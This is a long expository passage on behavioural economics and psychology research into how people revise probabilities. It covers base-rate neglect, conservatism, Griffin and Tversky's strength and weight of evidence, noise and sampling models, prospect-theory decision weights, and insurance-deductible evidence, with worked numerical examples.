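Suppose some evidence is four times as probable if A is true as if B is true. In one group the base rate of A is 70%, and in another it is 30%. Under Bayes' rule, the odds on A are 4 × 70/30, or 9.3, in the first group and 4 × 30/70, or 1.7, in the second. The probabilities of A are therefore 0.90 and 0.63. People who completely neglect the base rate use odds of 4 and answer 0.80 in both groups.

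In Grether's equation, both weights can be too low. Many of the experiments with bookbags and poker chips made the two bags equally likely, so the logarithm of the prior odds was 0 and only c, the weight on the evidence, could affect the answers. In Kahneman and Tversky's study of engineers and lawyers, the groups differed only in the base rate, and their average answers of 50% and 55% imply that d, the weight on the prior odds, was about 0.12.

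### Bingo cages

Grether doubted that economists could learn much from experiments with personality sketches, because an experimenter cannot control what a reader infers from a verbal description. He used bingo cages instead. Cage A held four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B held three of each. The experimenter chose between them by a draw from another cage, with a chance of 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 of choosing A. The experimenter then drew six balls from the chosen cage, replacing each one, and participants said which cage they thought the balls came from.

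A sample of four Ns and two Gs looks exactly like cage A, but it is only 1.4 times as probable under A as under B. If cage A had a 1/3 chance of being used, B is more likely, with a probability of 0.59, but a person who judges by resemblance says A. When cage A had a 2/3 chance, a sample of three Ns and three Gs looks like B even though A is more likely.

In *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, Grether (1980) reported that participants who were inexperienced or had no financial incentive neglected base rates, as the psychologists had predicted. The results for other participants were less clear. His 1992 follow-up, *Testing Bayes Rule and the Representativeness Heuristic*, found that people seemed to switch strategies between equivalent problems depending on which balls they had seen.

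*Are People Bayesian?* (El-Gamal and Grether, 1995) analysed 4,520 choices by 257 students at four Californian colleges. About half the students received a flat fee. The others could earn a $10 bonus if they named the right cage on one randomly selected task. The table gives the percentage who chose cage A after the two most revealing samples, with the correct probability of A in brackets.

| Chance of cage A before the draws | Three Ns and three Gs | Four Ns and two Gs |
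|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 9% (0.26) | 38% (0.41) |
| 1/2 | 14% (0.41) | 79% (0.58) |
| 2/3 | 57% (0.58) | 90% (0.74) |

The share who chose A after four Ns fell from 79% to 38% when the base rate dropped from 1/2 to 1/3. If everyone had judged by resemblance alone, the percentages in each column would have been the same, so base rates clearly mattered to many students. But 38% still chose A when B was more likely, and 43% chose B after three Ns when A was more likely.

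El-Gamal and Grether then looked for the small set of rules that best explained the choices, allowing for some random answers. With two rules, Bayes' rule best fitted the choices of 162 students, and a rule that ignores the base rate best fitted those of 95. When they allowed a third rule, the choices of 44 students were best fitted by a conservative rule, which gives the base rate too much weight. Bayes' rule was the best fit for 68% of the students who could earn the bonus and 58% of those who could not. An average d can therefore mislead, because a group with an average of 0.6 may consist mainly of people who use the base rate fully and people who ignore it.

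Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, reanalysed these data along with experiments by Charles Holt and Angela Smith, and again found that Bayes' rule was the best single model of people's choices. They also calculated efficiency, a person's chance of naming the right cage divided by the chance that Bayes' rule would give. Efficiency averaged above 96%, but mistakes in the Californian design barely lower the chance of being right. If the three base rates come up equally often, a student who ignores them will be right 67% of the time, compared with 70% for one who follows Bayes' rule, so ignoring the base rates also gives an efficiency of about 96%. High efficiency means that people lost little money in these experiments, but it is weak evidence that they weighted the base rates correctly.

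### What the pooled experiments found

Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, pooled results from 16 papers that used bookbags, cages or similar devices. The estimated weight was 0.20 on the evidence (c) and 0.60 on the base rate (d). In experiments that paid for accuracy, c was 0.38 and d was 0.43. Paid participants used the evidence better and the base rate worse, though the paid and unpaid experiments may have differed in other ways. With or without payment, both weights were far below 1, the value under Bayes' rule.

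The estimates from paid experiments would give answers of 0.71 and 0.54 in the earlier example, both too low, since Bayes' rule gives 0.90 and 0.63. But Benjamin estimated c and d in separate regressions, and c depends heavily on the kind of evidence. When people saw a single ball or chip, c averaged 0.70, or 0.86 in the paid experiments. A person with a c of 0.86 and a d of 0.43 would answer 0.83 and 0.70. The first answer is too low and the second too high, even though the person used the same weights for both.

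This removes much of the apparent conflict between the conservatism Edwards found and the overreaction Kahneman and Tversky found. Underweighting both the evidence and the base rate makes a person too cautious when the two agree, but when the evidence contradicts a strong base rate, neglecting the base rate can have a larger effect than underusing the evidence, and the person changes their mind too much.

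When people give the base rate little weight, evidence that favours a hypothesis can make them less confident in it. Dale Griffin and Tversky told participants that one hypothesis had a prior probability of 90%, then gave them a sample of ten results, six of which favoured it. The correct probability was about 95%, but the median answer was 70%.

Grether had also suspected that people would react most strongly when a sample exactly matched one of the cages, as four Ns and two Gs match cage A. His 1980 results supported this, but his later ones were inconclusive. Benjamin found almost no effect of an exact match across the pooled experiments, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. In Colin Camerer's experimental markets, people traded assets that paid out if a particular cage was in use, and prices were too high when the sample matched that cage. The error was small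 and shrank as the traders gained experience, so competition reduced the heuristic's effect on prices but did not remove it immediately.

### Strength and weight of evidence

The value of c also depends on sample size. In Tversky and Kahneman's urn problem, a sample of four red balls and one white justifies odds of 8 to 1 that the urn is mostly red, and a sample of twelve red and eight white justifies odds of 16 to 1. Most people find the first sample more convincing because 80% of it is red. In a similar comparison by Jonathan Evans and A. E. Dusoir, more than two thirds of participants thought that eight heads in ten tosses were better evidence of a biased coin than 70 heads in 100.

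Kahneman and Tversky had tested this in 1972 by changing the sample size while keeping the proportion fixed. Participants judged which of two decks a sample of cards came from. One deck had two thirds of one kind of card and one third of another, and the other deck had the reverse.

| Cards favouring one deck and the other | Correct probability | Median answer | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
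| 8 and 4 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 40 and 20 | 0.999999 | 0.70 | 0.06 |

Ten times as much evidence hardly changed the answers. Someone who believed the last answer would accept £70 for a bet worth almost exactly £100. Later experiments found that people take some account of sample size, so these results are extreme. But every study Benjamin found on the question reported a lower c for larger samples.

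In 1992 Griffin and Tversky proposed a general explanation in which people form an impression from the strength of the evidence, meaning how extreme it is, and then adjust too little for its weight, meaning how reliable it is. In a sample of coloured balls, strength is the surplus of one colour as a proportion of the sample, and weight is the sample size.

For two urns with opposite proportions and equal prior odds, Bayes' rule makes the log odds proportional to strength multiplied by weight. Benjamin's pooled data instead fit

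log odds ∝ strength^0.85 × weight^0.41

In the urn problem, the first sample has a strength of 0.6 (three surplus red balls out of five) and a weight of 5. The second has a strength of 0.2 and a weight of 20. Under Bayes' rule, the second sample provides 4/3 as much evidence as the first on this scale. With the exponents that people seem to use, it provides only about 0.7 times as much, which reproduces the mistaken preference for the first sample.

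Griffin and Tversky's participants overreacted to samples of three and five and underreacted to samples of nine or more. Griffin and Tversky suggested that this could reconcile conservatism with the law of small numbers. One weakness of this suggestion is that the scientists whom Tversky and Kahneman surveyed in 1971 were considering samples of 15 to 100, sizes at which Griffin and Tversky found underreaction. Constantinos Antoniou and colleagues also repeated the experiment with fuller incentives and, after allowing for participants' attitudes to risk, found underreaction at every sample size.

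### Weak and strong signals

People are more likely to overreact when each observation does little to distinguish between the hypotheses. In another of Griffin and Tversky's experiments, participants saw the results of 12 draws. When the two hypotheses implied success rates of 60% and 50%, the correct probability of the first hypothesis after ten successes was 0.80, and the median answer was 0.85. When the rates were 60% and 25%, the correct probability after seven successes was 0.95, and the median answer was 0.60. Griffin and Tversky thought that people focus on how well the sample fits the hypothesis they are judging and pay too little attention to how badly it fits the alternative.

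Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler (2025) tested the effect of signal strength much more widely. They proposed that people know which way a signal should move their estimate but are unsure how far, so they treat every signal as closer to average strength than it is. Suppose an average signal raises a probability from 50% to 65%. A person who moves each signal halfway toward that average, on a logarithmic scale of strength, will answer 56% when the correct answer is 52%, and 79% when it is 95%. Augenblick and colleagues found overreaction to weak signals and underreaction to strong ones in abstract and more realistic experiments, and in prices from sports betting and financial markets. The market data matter because the people who set those prices had money at stake and chances to learn.

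Cuimin Ba, Aislinn Bohren and Alex Imas found that the number of possibilities matters too. Their participants mostly underreacted to information when there were only two possible states, as in the bookbag experiments, and overreacted when there were more. They propose that people faced with many possibilities attend mainly to those the new information brings to mind, which is close to representativeness, and then process the information imprecisely. Experiments with two urns may therefore have made conservatism look more common than it is. Investors usually face more than two possibilities and receive weak signals about them.

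### Correct probabilities read with noise

If people respond to signals they cannot gauge exactly, some of their errors may come from imprecision and not from a heuristic. Several researchers have developed this idea into full alternatives to the heuristics. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed the simplest in 2014. In their model, people estimate an event's probability by counting instances in memory, as probability theory would recommend, but have a small chance e of misreading each one. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is

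(1 − 2e)P + e

If e is 0.1, people will on average judge a 5% chance to be 14% and a 95% chance to be 86%. Random misreading therefore biases their average estimates toward 50%.

The most distinctive prediction is that people's average estimates should satisfy the equation P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B), which holds for any two events. Each side has two estimates, so the errors from misreading should cancel. Costello and Watts found that average estimates came very close to satisfying the equation, which there would be no reason to expect if people judged each event by resemblance. The errors should not cancel when one side has more terms than the other. In Tversky and Koehler's experiment, students gave three kinds of natural death a total of 73% but natural causes as a whole only 58%, a difference that a misreading rate of 7.5% would produce.

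The noise model doesn't easily explain the Linda result. Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, so if noise affects both estimates equally, people should rank them wrongly at most half the time. When people chose directly between the two, 85% ranked them wrongly. Costello and Watts replied that people misread conjunctions more often because they have to combine two events. To fit the average estimates in the 2021 replication (9.9% for bank tellers and 18.8% for feminist bank tellers), the rate of misreading would have to be nearly twice as high for the conjunction, or higher. That is possible, but a rate chosen to fit the result doesn't explain it without a separate measurement of the noise.

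Griffin and Tversky's results raise a second problem for the explanation that people misread at a fixed rate. Three successes out of three, four out of five, six out of nine and ten out of 17 all contain three more successes than failures, and in their experiment all four samples justified a probability of 0.77. The median answers were too high for the two small samples and too low for the two large ones. A fixed rate of misreading predicts the same answer for all four, and noise of this kind cannot push the average above 0.77.

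### A few imagined cases

Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater (2020) gave the pull toward 50% a rational purpose. In their model, a person judges a probability by imagining a few cases and counting how many fit. A small sample often gives an extreme answer by chance, so a sensible person combines the count with a mild initial assumption that the probability could be anything. If S of N imagined cases fit, one version of the rule gives

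estimate = (S + 1) ÷ (N + 2)

If someone imagines five cases and none fit, they answer 1/7, or 14%, rather than rashly concluding that the event is impossible. If conjunctions are harder to imagine, people may manage only two cases, and if neither fits, they answer 1/4, or 25%. The model can therefore explain why people give an unlikely conjunction a higher average probability than one of its parts. Each estimate is more accurate than the raw count would be, even though the estimates are incoherent as a set.

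This sampling model and Costello and Watts's noise model make the same average predictions for single events and conjunctions. They differ for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of snow given that it is cold. In the sampling model, people imagine only cold days and count the snowy ones, while in the noise model they divide one noisy probability estimate by another. In two experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that average conditional judgments fitted the sampling model better.

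A 2025 test was less favourable to the sampling model. Jiaqi Huang, Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues collected one of the largest sets of probability judgments to date and compared the model with their own, which borrows its rules for combining events from quantum theory. They found that people generally tended to overestimate probabilities. A symmetrical pull toward 50% cannot produce this, because it lowers the average estimate for no rain by as much as it raises the average estimate for rain. An initial assumption that favours high probabilities would let the model fit this result, but the rule seemed rational because its initial assumption was neutral.

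### Limited thinking time

Other researchers accept that people use shortcuts but argue that these make good use of limited time. Falk Lieder, Tom Griffiths and Ming Hsu (2018) applied this argument to availability. Suppose a decision carries a 1% chance of losing £1,000 and otherwise costs nothing, so the expected loss is £10. A person who imagines ten outcomes in proportion to their probability has a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never imagining the loss, in which case they will treat the risk as zero.

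Lieder and colleagues showed that such a person would do better to imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by how far their utility is from the average. This product is 0.01 × 990 = 9.9 for the loss and 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 for no loss. The two are equal, so the person should imagine the loss half the time, then give each imagined loss less weight to correct for imagining it so often. This reduces the chance of overlooking the loss to 0.1%. If someone later asks how likely the loss is, a person who forgets the correction will overestimate it, because it came to mind so easily.

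This explains why people overestimate the frequency of extreme outcomes, as Lieder and colleagues found, and why fear would influence judgments of probability, as Tversky and Kahneman had suggested. It does not explain the experiment with famous names. Listeners had no reason to oversample Elizabeth Taylor, because nothing good or bad depended on whether she was on the list. It also does not fit easily with Pachur's 2024 reanalysis, in which people's estimates of dramatic causes of death showed no reliable bias.

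Lieder and other colleagues explain anchoring in the same way: a person stops adjusting when the extra accuracy from another step isn't worth the time it would take. This fits their finding that people relied more on a starting number when time was costly, but it doesn't fit the studies by Röseler and colleagues, in which time pressure had practically no effect.

### Uncertainty about one's own reasoning

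Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) measured people's doubts directly. After each answer, participants said how certain they were that the best answer lay close to their own. Enke and Graeber call the remaining doubt cognitive uncertainty. It concerns the participant's own reasoning, and a person can have it even when the problem states every probability exactly. Their model is

answer = λ × correct answer + (1 − λ) × default

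where the default is what a person would say without working on the problem, often 50%, and λ is lower when the person is less certain. With a λ of 0.5, the answers to the first example in this section would be 0.70 and 0.57, close to the 0.71 and 0.54 implied by the pooled c and d from paid experiments. One source of error can therefore look like separate neglect of evidence and base rates.

Participants who reported more uncertainty gave answers closer to the middle, both when they revised probabilities and when they valued gambles with known chances. Making the problems more complicated had the same effect. These findings are hard to explain by resemblance, because a person who finds Tom W. very similar to a computer scientist should be confident in the answer. They also affect how economists interpret choices, because someone who values a 10% chance of a prize too highly and a 90% chance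 too low may be unsure how to value gambles, rather than applying a settled decision weight.

The simple version of this model does not fit the results for weak signals. When the correct answer is 0.80 and people say 0.85, their answer is too far from 0.50, and no value of λ between 0 and 1 can produce that error. Augenblick and colleagues still assume that people fall back on a default, but they make it an average signal strength. Their version fits the results for both weak and strong signals. It also shows how much the explanation depends on the default, which researchers need to measure or fix in advance if the model is to predict anything new.

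### Described and experienced problems

These accounts all concern what happens in a person's head. Lejarraga and Hertwig instead attribute part of the poor results after 1970 to a change in the experiments, in which participants went from watching chips to reading descriptions. They coded 604 experiments to document this change. The table compares the studies that Peterson and Beach reviewed in 1967 with those in Kahneman and Tversky's four main papers from 1971 to 1973.

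| | Older studies | Kahneman and Tversky |
|---|---|---|
| Participants received feedback | 56% | 0% |
| Participants had practice | 40% | 7% |
| Objects such as chips or dice were physically present | 66% | 3% |
| Median number of answers per person | 77.5 | 3 |

In their 1972 paper, Kahneman and Tversky gave the problems as classroom quizzes, with a few questions for each student and at most two minutes per question. Later researchers kept to this style, and in studies of Bayesian reasoning published after 1974, the median number of answers was 7. Researchers paid participants in 37% of the older experiments and 33% of the newer ones, so incentives cannot explain the difference in results.

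Experiments that directly compare the two formats support the argument. Christin Schulze and Hertwig gave adults problems that required Bayes' rule. Those who read the statistics answered correctly 18% of the time, compared with 79% for those who learned them by watching cases one at a time. In Bonnie Armstrong and Julia Spaniol's study of medical screening, errors were about five times as large when people read a summary as when they saw a series of patients.

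However, people who watch the cases face a different task. Someone who has seen twelve patients test positive, of whom three were ill, can answer 25% without combining a base rate with a likelihood ratio. As with the frequency formats that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage used, part of the calculation is already done. The results show that people can learn a probability well from experience, but not that they become better at inferring one.

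The older experiments confirm that experience does not reliably correct people's judgments. Edwards's participants had physical chips, repeated practice and feedback, and they still revised their beliefs far too little. Benjamin describes two attempts to train people by telling them the correct probability after every problem. In one, participants showed no detectable improvement over 200 trials, except perhaps at the very start. In the other, underreaction disappeared, mostly within the first ten problems. But when those participants moved on to a new problem that untrained people usually get right, they overreacted, apparently because they had learned to give more extreme answers.

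Learning from experience can also cause errors. People who learn about a gamble by sampling it often miss rare outcomes. Lejarraga and Hertwig note that these people tend to choose as if they underweighted rare events, while people who read a description choose as if they overweighted them. The change of method therefore explains part of the contrast between the two periods, particularly in the use of base rates, but it does not explain why the people in Edwards's laboratory were conservative.

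### The taxi problem

Some results fit none of the rational accounts. Kahneman and Tversky devised a problem in which 85% of a city's taxis are Blue and 15% are Green. A taxi causes an accident at night, and a witness says it was Green. In tests, the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so the odds that the taxi was Green are 4 × 15/85, or 0.71, and the probability is 41%.

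When Maya Bar-Hillel gave this problem to people who had finished high school, about 10% came close to the right answer. The most common answer, given by 36%, was 80%. Noise, a neutral initial assumption and a default of 50% would all move the average answer from 41% toward 50%, but none of them would make 80% the most common answer. Limited thinking time could explain why a person who starts from the witness's 80% stops there, but not why people start from that number rather than the 15%. In 2025 Pedro Bordalo and colleagues reported that answers to such problems bunch at several separate values, whereas random error around a correct calculation would spread them out. They also found that irrelevant changes in the description can shift people from one of these values to another.

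The wording of the base rate also matters. When Tversky and Kahneman said that 85% of the city's taxi accidents, rather than 85% of its taxis, involved the Blue company, far fewer people ignored the figure. This change is partly reasonable, because a company's share of accidents is better evidence about an accident than its share of taxis. But the models of noise, sampling and default answers all begin with the probabilities in the problem, which are the same in both versions, so they cannot predict the difference. Bar-Hillel proposed that people rank information by how relevant it seems and use what ranks highest. This explanation fits the results better, but it describes another heuristic.

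Even an empty sample can change people's beliefs. Michael Troutman and James Shanteau drew beads from one of two boxes, and after two beads that favoured one box, participants gave it an average probability of 69.9%. After a further draw that contained no beads, the average fell to 66.9%. When the empty draw came first, participants stayed at 50%, so they understood that it was uninformative. Benjamin takes the drop as a sign that the act of revising a belief leads people to discount what they already knew. The drop is small and comes from a single study, but someone who paid £69.90 for a bet that paid £100 if the beads came from that box, and sold it for £66.90 after the empty draw, would lose £3 without having learned anything.

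## Modelling a decision maker who uses the heuristics

A person who accepts less for a bet after an empty draw has changed a belief. People with correct beliefs can also depart from expected utility, by giving a known probability too much or too little weight in their choice. Kahneman and Tversky distinguished the two errors in 1979, when they introduced prospect theory, their account of how people choose between gambles. People overestimate a rare event when they think it is more likely than it is, and overweight it when it influences their choice more than their own estimate of its probability justifies.

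Their evidence for overweighting came from gambles with stated probabilities. Of 72 participants, 72% preferred a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds to a sure gain of 5 pounds, and 83% preferred a sure loss of 5 pounds to a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000. Availability cannot explain these choices, because nobody had to estimate a probability. People do have to estimate the probability of a flood or a plane crash, and then overestimating it and overweighting it can both make the rare event more influential.

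### Judging first, weighting second

Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty*, put both errors into one model. A person first judges the probability of an event A and then turns that judgment into a decision weight. A gamble that pays x if A happens, and otherwise nothing, has the value

V(x, A) = v(x) × w[P(A)]

Here P(A) is the judged probability, v(x) is the value of the prize, and w is a function that researchers measure from choices with known probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that w turns a 1% chance of a gain into a weight of about 5.5%, and a 50% chance into 42%.

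Suppose a raffle ticket has a 1% chance of winning $100, but some buyers think the chance is 3% because they easily remember past winners. If v(x) is the amount of money, the ticket is worth the following to four buyers.

| Buyer | Judged probability | Decision weight | Value of ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes neither error | 1% | 1% | $1 |
| Only overestimates | 3% | 3% | $3 |
| Only overweights | 1% | 5.5% | $5.50 |
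| Makes both errors | 3% | 10% | $10 |

Representativeness and availability enter the model through P(A). An anchor can also enter through P(A), but in the experiments with gambles and keyboards it moved the stated price directly, and the formula has no term for that effect.

Fox and Tversky tested the model by measuring the stages separately. Basketball fans judged how likely particular teams, divisions and conferences were to win the 1995 professional playoffs. They also stated the sure sum they valued as much as a prize that depended on the result. In another task they valued gambles with known odds that depended on drawing a poker chip from an urn. A fan who gives a team a 30% chance and values a known 30% chance of the prize at $25 should also value the bet on the team at $25. This prediction requires no assumption about the shape of v or w.

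The fans' answers fitted the two-stage model but broke a rule of expected utility theory. Under that theory, someone who dislikes risk should never value separate bets on the parts of an event at more in total than a single bet on the whole event. For example, if utility is the square root of money, a 50% chance of $100 is worth $25, and two separate 25% chances are worth $6.25 each. The fans valued the parts at more in total than the whole, which is expected if judged probabilities follow support theory and grow when a description lists more possibilities.

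A fan might know more about some teams than others, so Fox and Tversky ran a second experiment in which everyone learned about the same simulated economy. When they divided the possible movements of its indicators into two events, the judged probabilities added up to almost exactly 1, and the valuations satisfied the rule. When they divided the possibilities more finely, the judged probabilities of the parts added up to more than that of the whole, and the valuations violated the rule. This pattern suggests that the first stage, judging probability, caused the violations in the valuations.

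Professional options traders allow an even clearer separation of errors in belief from errors in weighting, because training had apparently removed only their weighting errors. Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, found that traders priced gambles with known chances at their expected value, so for them w(p) was p. Yet their prices for gambles on future stock values violated expected utility theory, which Fox and colleagues attributed to judged probabilities that were not additive.

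The two-stage model cannot easily explain a preference that depends on neither probability nor money. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject preferred betting on their own judgment to betting on a chance event they thought equally likely, and paid a significant premium to do so. An observer who inferred these people's probabilities from their bets, as Ramsey and de Finetti proposed, would overestimate their confidence. Fox and Tversky suggested a more general model in which the weight also depends on the source of the uncertainty.

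### An urn that runs down

Measuring P(A) is enough to predict a choice, but a theory should also predict what P(A) will be. As Benjamin observes, representativeness has several components, and each attempt to formalize it has dealt with only one.

Matthew Rabin's 2002 model of the law of small numbers describes a person who knows how often a process succeeds but thinks of each result as a ball drawn from a small urn without replacement. If the urn holds five heads and five tails, the person puts the probability of a second head after a first at 4/9, or 44%, which is the gambler's fallacy. With 1,000 balls it would be 499/999, or almost 50%, so a smaller urn means a stronger bias.

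The same urn also makes people overreact to short runs. Suppose good financial analysts make a successful forecast in 3/4 of years, average ones in 1/2 and poor ones in 1/4. An investor imagines an urn of four balls for each analyst and refills it after every two draws. The investor's probabilities for two successes in a row are

- good analyst: 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 (correct value 9/16)
- average analyst: 2/4 × 1/3 = 1/6 (correct value 1/4)
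- poor analyst: 1/4 × 0 = 0 (correct value 1/16)

The investor therefore thinks a good analyst is three times as likely as an average one to have two successes, when the correct ratio is 2.25.

If every analyst is average, then over many two-year periods 25% of records will show two successes, 25% two failures and 50% one of each. The investor expected average analysts to produce 17%, 17% and 67%, and believes that a market of half good and half poor analysts would produce exactly the observed percentages. Because the investor thinks luck must even out quickly, he or she becomes certain that analysts differ in skill, and more data of this kind will not correct the mistake. The investor would pay up to $75 for a bet that pays $100 if an analyst who has just had two successes has another, although the bet is worth $50.

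Refilling the urn every two draws is an artificial assumption that keeps it from running out. In 2010 Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos replaced the urn with a belief that good luck tends to be followed by bad luck, an influence that fades over time. Their investor expects a short streak to reverse and a long one to continue. Neither model explains why people underestimate how closely large samples match their population. Benjamin, Rabin and Collin Raymond modelled that error in 2016 by assuming that people treat the underlying rate as if it varied from one sample to the next. Combining their model with either earlier one for the same person is awkward, because the earlier models assume people expect too little variation between samples and theirs assumes people expect too much.

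### Types that stand out

Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer modelled another component, the resemblance between a case and a category. In their 2010 model, people judge a hypothesis by its most typical examples and neglect the rest. In the earlier illustration, Linda's description fitted 20 feminist bank tellers and 9 others. Someone asked about bank tellers thinks of a typical one, who is not a feminist, and so considers only the 9, but considers all 20 when asked about feminist bank tellers.

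With Pedro Bordalo and Katherine Coffman, they published a more general version in 2016. A person judging how common a type t is in a group G inflates its true share according to how much more common it is there than elsewhere:

judged share ∝ P(t|G) × [P(t|G) ÷ P(t|not G)]^θ

The person then rescales the results to add up to 1. The number θ measures the strength of the distortion, and the judgments are correct when θ is 0.

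Suppose 10% of people in one country have red hair, compared with 1% elsewhere. With θ = 1, red hair receives a weight of 0.10 × (0.10/0.01) = 1, and other colours receive 0.90 × (0.90/0.99) = 0.82. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the judged share of red hair is 1/1.82, or 55%. With θ = 0.5 it is 27%. If red hair were equally common everywhere, the judged share would be the correct 10% at any θ. People in this model exaggerate real differences between groups but do not invent them. Bordalo and colleagues found this pattern in surveys in which American liberals and conservatives guessed one another's views.

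The formula also predicts that people will judge Steve more likely to be a librarian than a farmer. In the earlier example, his description fitted 4 of 10 librarians and 20 of 200 farmers, so the correct probability that he is a librarian is 4/24, or 17%. Among the men whom the description does not fit, 6 of 186, or 3%, are librarians. With θ = 1, the judged probability that Steve is a librarian is again about 55%.

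However, the formula gets this answer by giving the base rate full weight and exaggerating the evidence. It treats the description as 24 times as common among librarians as among farmers, when it is four times as common. In Grether's equation, this means a c above 1 and a d of exactly 1, which is questionable because the pooled experiments put both below 1. The formula also fails for Dick, whose description gave no clue to his profession. It leaves his probability of being an engineer at 30% in one group and 70% in the other, but the median answer in both was 50%.

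The formula has done better with forecasts that people revise as news arrives. For variables with a bell-shaped distribution, it implies that people overshoot each justified revision by a proportion θ. If news justifies raising a growth forecast from 4% to 6%, a forecaster with θ = 0.5 raises it to 7%. In 2020 Bordalo, Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Shleifer reported that individual professional forecasters typically overreacted to economic news, although the average forecast underreacted. They attribute the difference to each forecaster seeing only part of the news, which makes the average move too little even when every individual overreacts.

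### Memory as the common cause

The more recent models derive such distortions from recall. In *Memory and Probability* (2023), Bordalo, Gennaioli, Shleifer and two colleagues assume, as the sampling models do, that people judge a probability by sampling remembered cases. But in their model, people more readily recall cases similar to the question, and these block the recall of others. Suppose a homeowner has 100 cases of damage in memory, ten from floods and 90 from a mixture of fires, storms and burst pipes. The flood cases resemble one another and a question about floods, so they are easier to recall. If the homeowner recalls 60% of them and 20% of the rest, the judged share of floods is 6 ÷ (6 + 18), or 25%, instead of 10%.

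Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues tested blocked recall directly in an experiment published in 2021. Participants saw two groups of images with different mixtures of colours. When the researchers made a colour rarer in one group, participants remembered it as more common in the other group, which had not changed. The red-hair formula predicts this result, and the researchers controlled the comparison group, so they did not have to guess it.

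Memory models also predict that some information fades faster than other information. In experiments by Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann (2024), participants received information either as a statistic or as a story about a single case. After one day, the effect of statistics on their beliefs had fallen by 73%, and the effect of stories by 32%. A base rate is a statistic and a personality sketch is close to a story, so a base rate that people used when they read it may have little influence by the time they choose.

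Modellers can adjust similarity after the fact as easily as they once could representativeness, so the most useful tests measure it separately. Bordalo and colleagues did this in studies of how people judged the risks of Covid in 2020 and of cyberattacks. People drew on bad experiences from other parts of their lives, and the measured similarity of those experiences to the new danger helped explain why people disagreed about it.

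### One premium, several explanations

All of these models concern beliefs, but economists usually see only choices. Suppose someone will pay at most $4,000 to insure against a $200,000 loss that has a 1% chance of happening. The expected loss is $2,000. If utility equals money, the person would make the same choice whether they believed the chance was 2% or believed the correct 1% and gave it double weight.

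Ordinary risk aversion could also explain the payment. Someone with $250,000 and logarithmic utility, for whom each extra dollar matters less the richer they are, would pay $3,991 even if they believed the true rate and didn't distort the weights. The explanations differ in how the person would behave after learning and accepting the true rate.

| Explanation | Believed chance | Decision weight | Highest price before learning the rate | Highest price afterwards |
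|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 2% | 2% | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Overweighting | 1% | 2% | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Risk aversion | 1% | 1% | $3,991 | $3,991 |

If the policy costs $3,000, publishing the true rate will make the first person cancel but won't change what the other two do. A government that wants people to stop overpaying for insurance therefore needs to know which kind of buyer is common.

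Economists can separate risk aversion from the other two by observing a second price. If the loss were $100,000 and its chance still 1%, the people in the first two rows would pay $2,000, half as much as before. The person with logarithmic utility would pay only $1,274, because a smaller loss would leave them with more money.

Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, used this approach with real insurance choices. Their main sample was 4,170 American households that had bought car and home insurance from the same company. Each household chose its deductible, the amount it would pay before the insurer paid anything, from several options. The prices a household will pay to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500 and from $500 to $250 together show how much of its caution comes from the curvature of utility.

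After allowing for that curvature, Barseghyan and colleagues estimated that households acted as if a 2% chance of a claim were 8%, a 5% chance were 11% and a 10% chance were 16%. Lowering a deductible by $500 saves an average of $10 a year when the chance of a claim is 2%, but a household that treats the chance as 8% would pay about $40 for it. These distortions generally affected choices more than risk aversion did. Barseghyan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell from the data whether households overestimated the chance of a claim or overweighted it.

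*Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) proposes a way to tell the two apart. The method relies on how modern versions of prospect theory assign weights. The original version could predict that people would choose dominated options, so later theorists applied the weighting function to the chance of losing *at least* a certain amount. The worst outcome then receives the weight of its own probability, and the next worst receives only the increase in weight from adding its probability.

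Suppose a household has a 9% chance of a car claim and a 9% chance of a home claim, and ignores the chance that both happen. The weighting function in the paper turns 9% into 14.6% and 18% into 18.9%. The claim with the larger deductible therefore gets a weight of 14.6%, and the other gets 18.9 − 14.6, or 4.3%. If the household raises its car deductible above its home deductible, the weight on a car claim rises from 4.3% to 14.6%. A household that believes each claim has a 14.6% chance gives both claims that weight, whatever the deductibles.

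The jump makes people who overweight probabilities more likely to choose equal deductibles. In simulations of 5,000 buyers with four possible deductibles for each policy, the correlation between a buyer's two choices was 0.70 for those who overweighted probabilities and 0.05 for those with false beliefs. Barseghyan and colleagues then fitted the false-belief model to the choices of the simulated overweighters, and the best fit gave a correlation of only 0.03.

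Real buyers might choose matching deductibles for simpler reasons. Someone who has just agreed to a $500 deductible for the car may anchor on that figure when choosing one for the house. The test also requires people to consider both policies together, whereas *The Nature of Risk Preferences* assumes that households decide on each policy separately. If they do, each decision has only two outcomes and the difference between the models disappears.

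### Asking people what they believe

A more direct solution is to ask people for their subjective probabilities. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argued that economists should collect these along with data on choices, because different combinations of preferences and expectations can produce the same behaviour. Economists usually assume instead that people's expectations are correct given what they could know. Manski finds this generally implausible, since people forming expectations face the same problems of inference as the economists who study them. Benjamin suspects that economists long neglected errors of belief partly because many of their datasets lacked data on beliefs.

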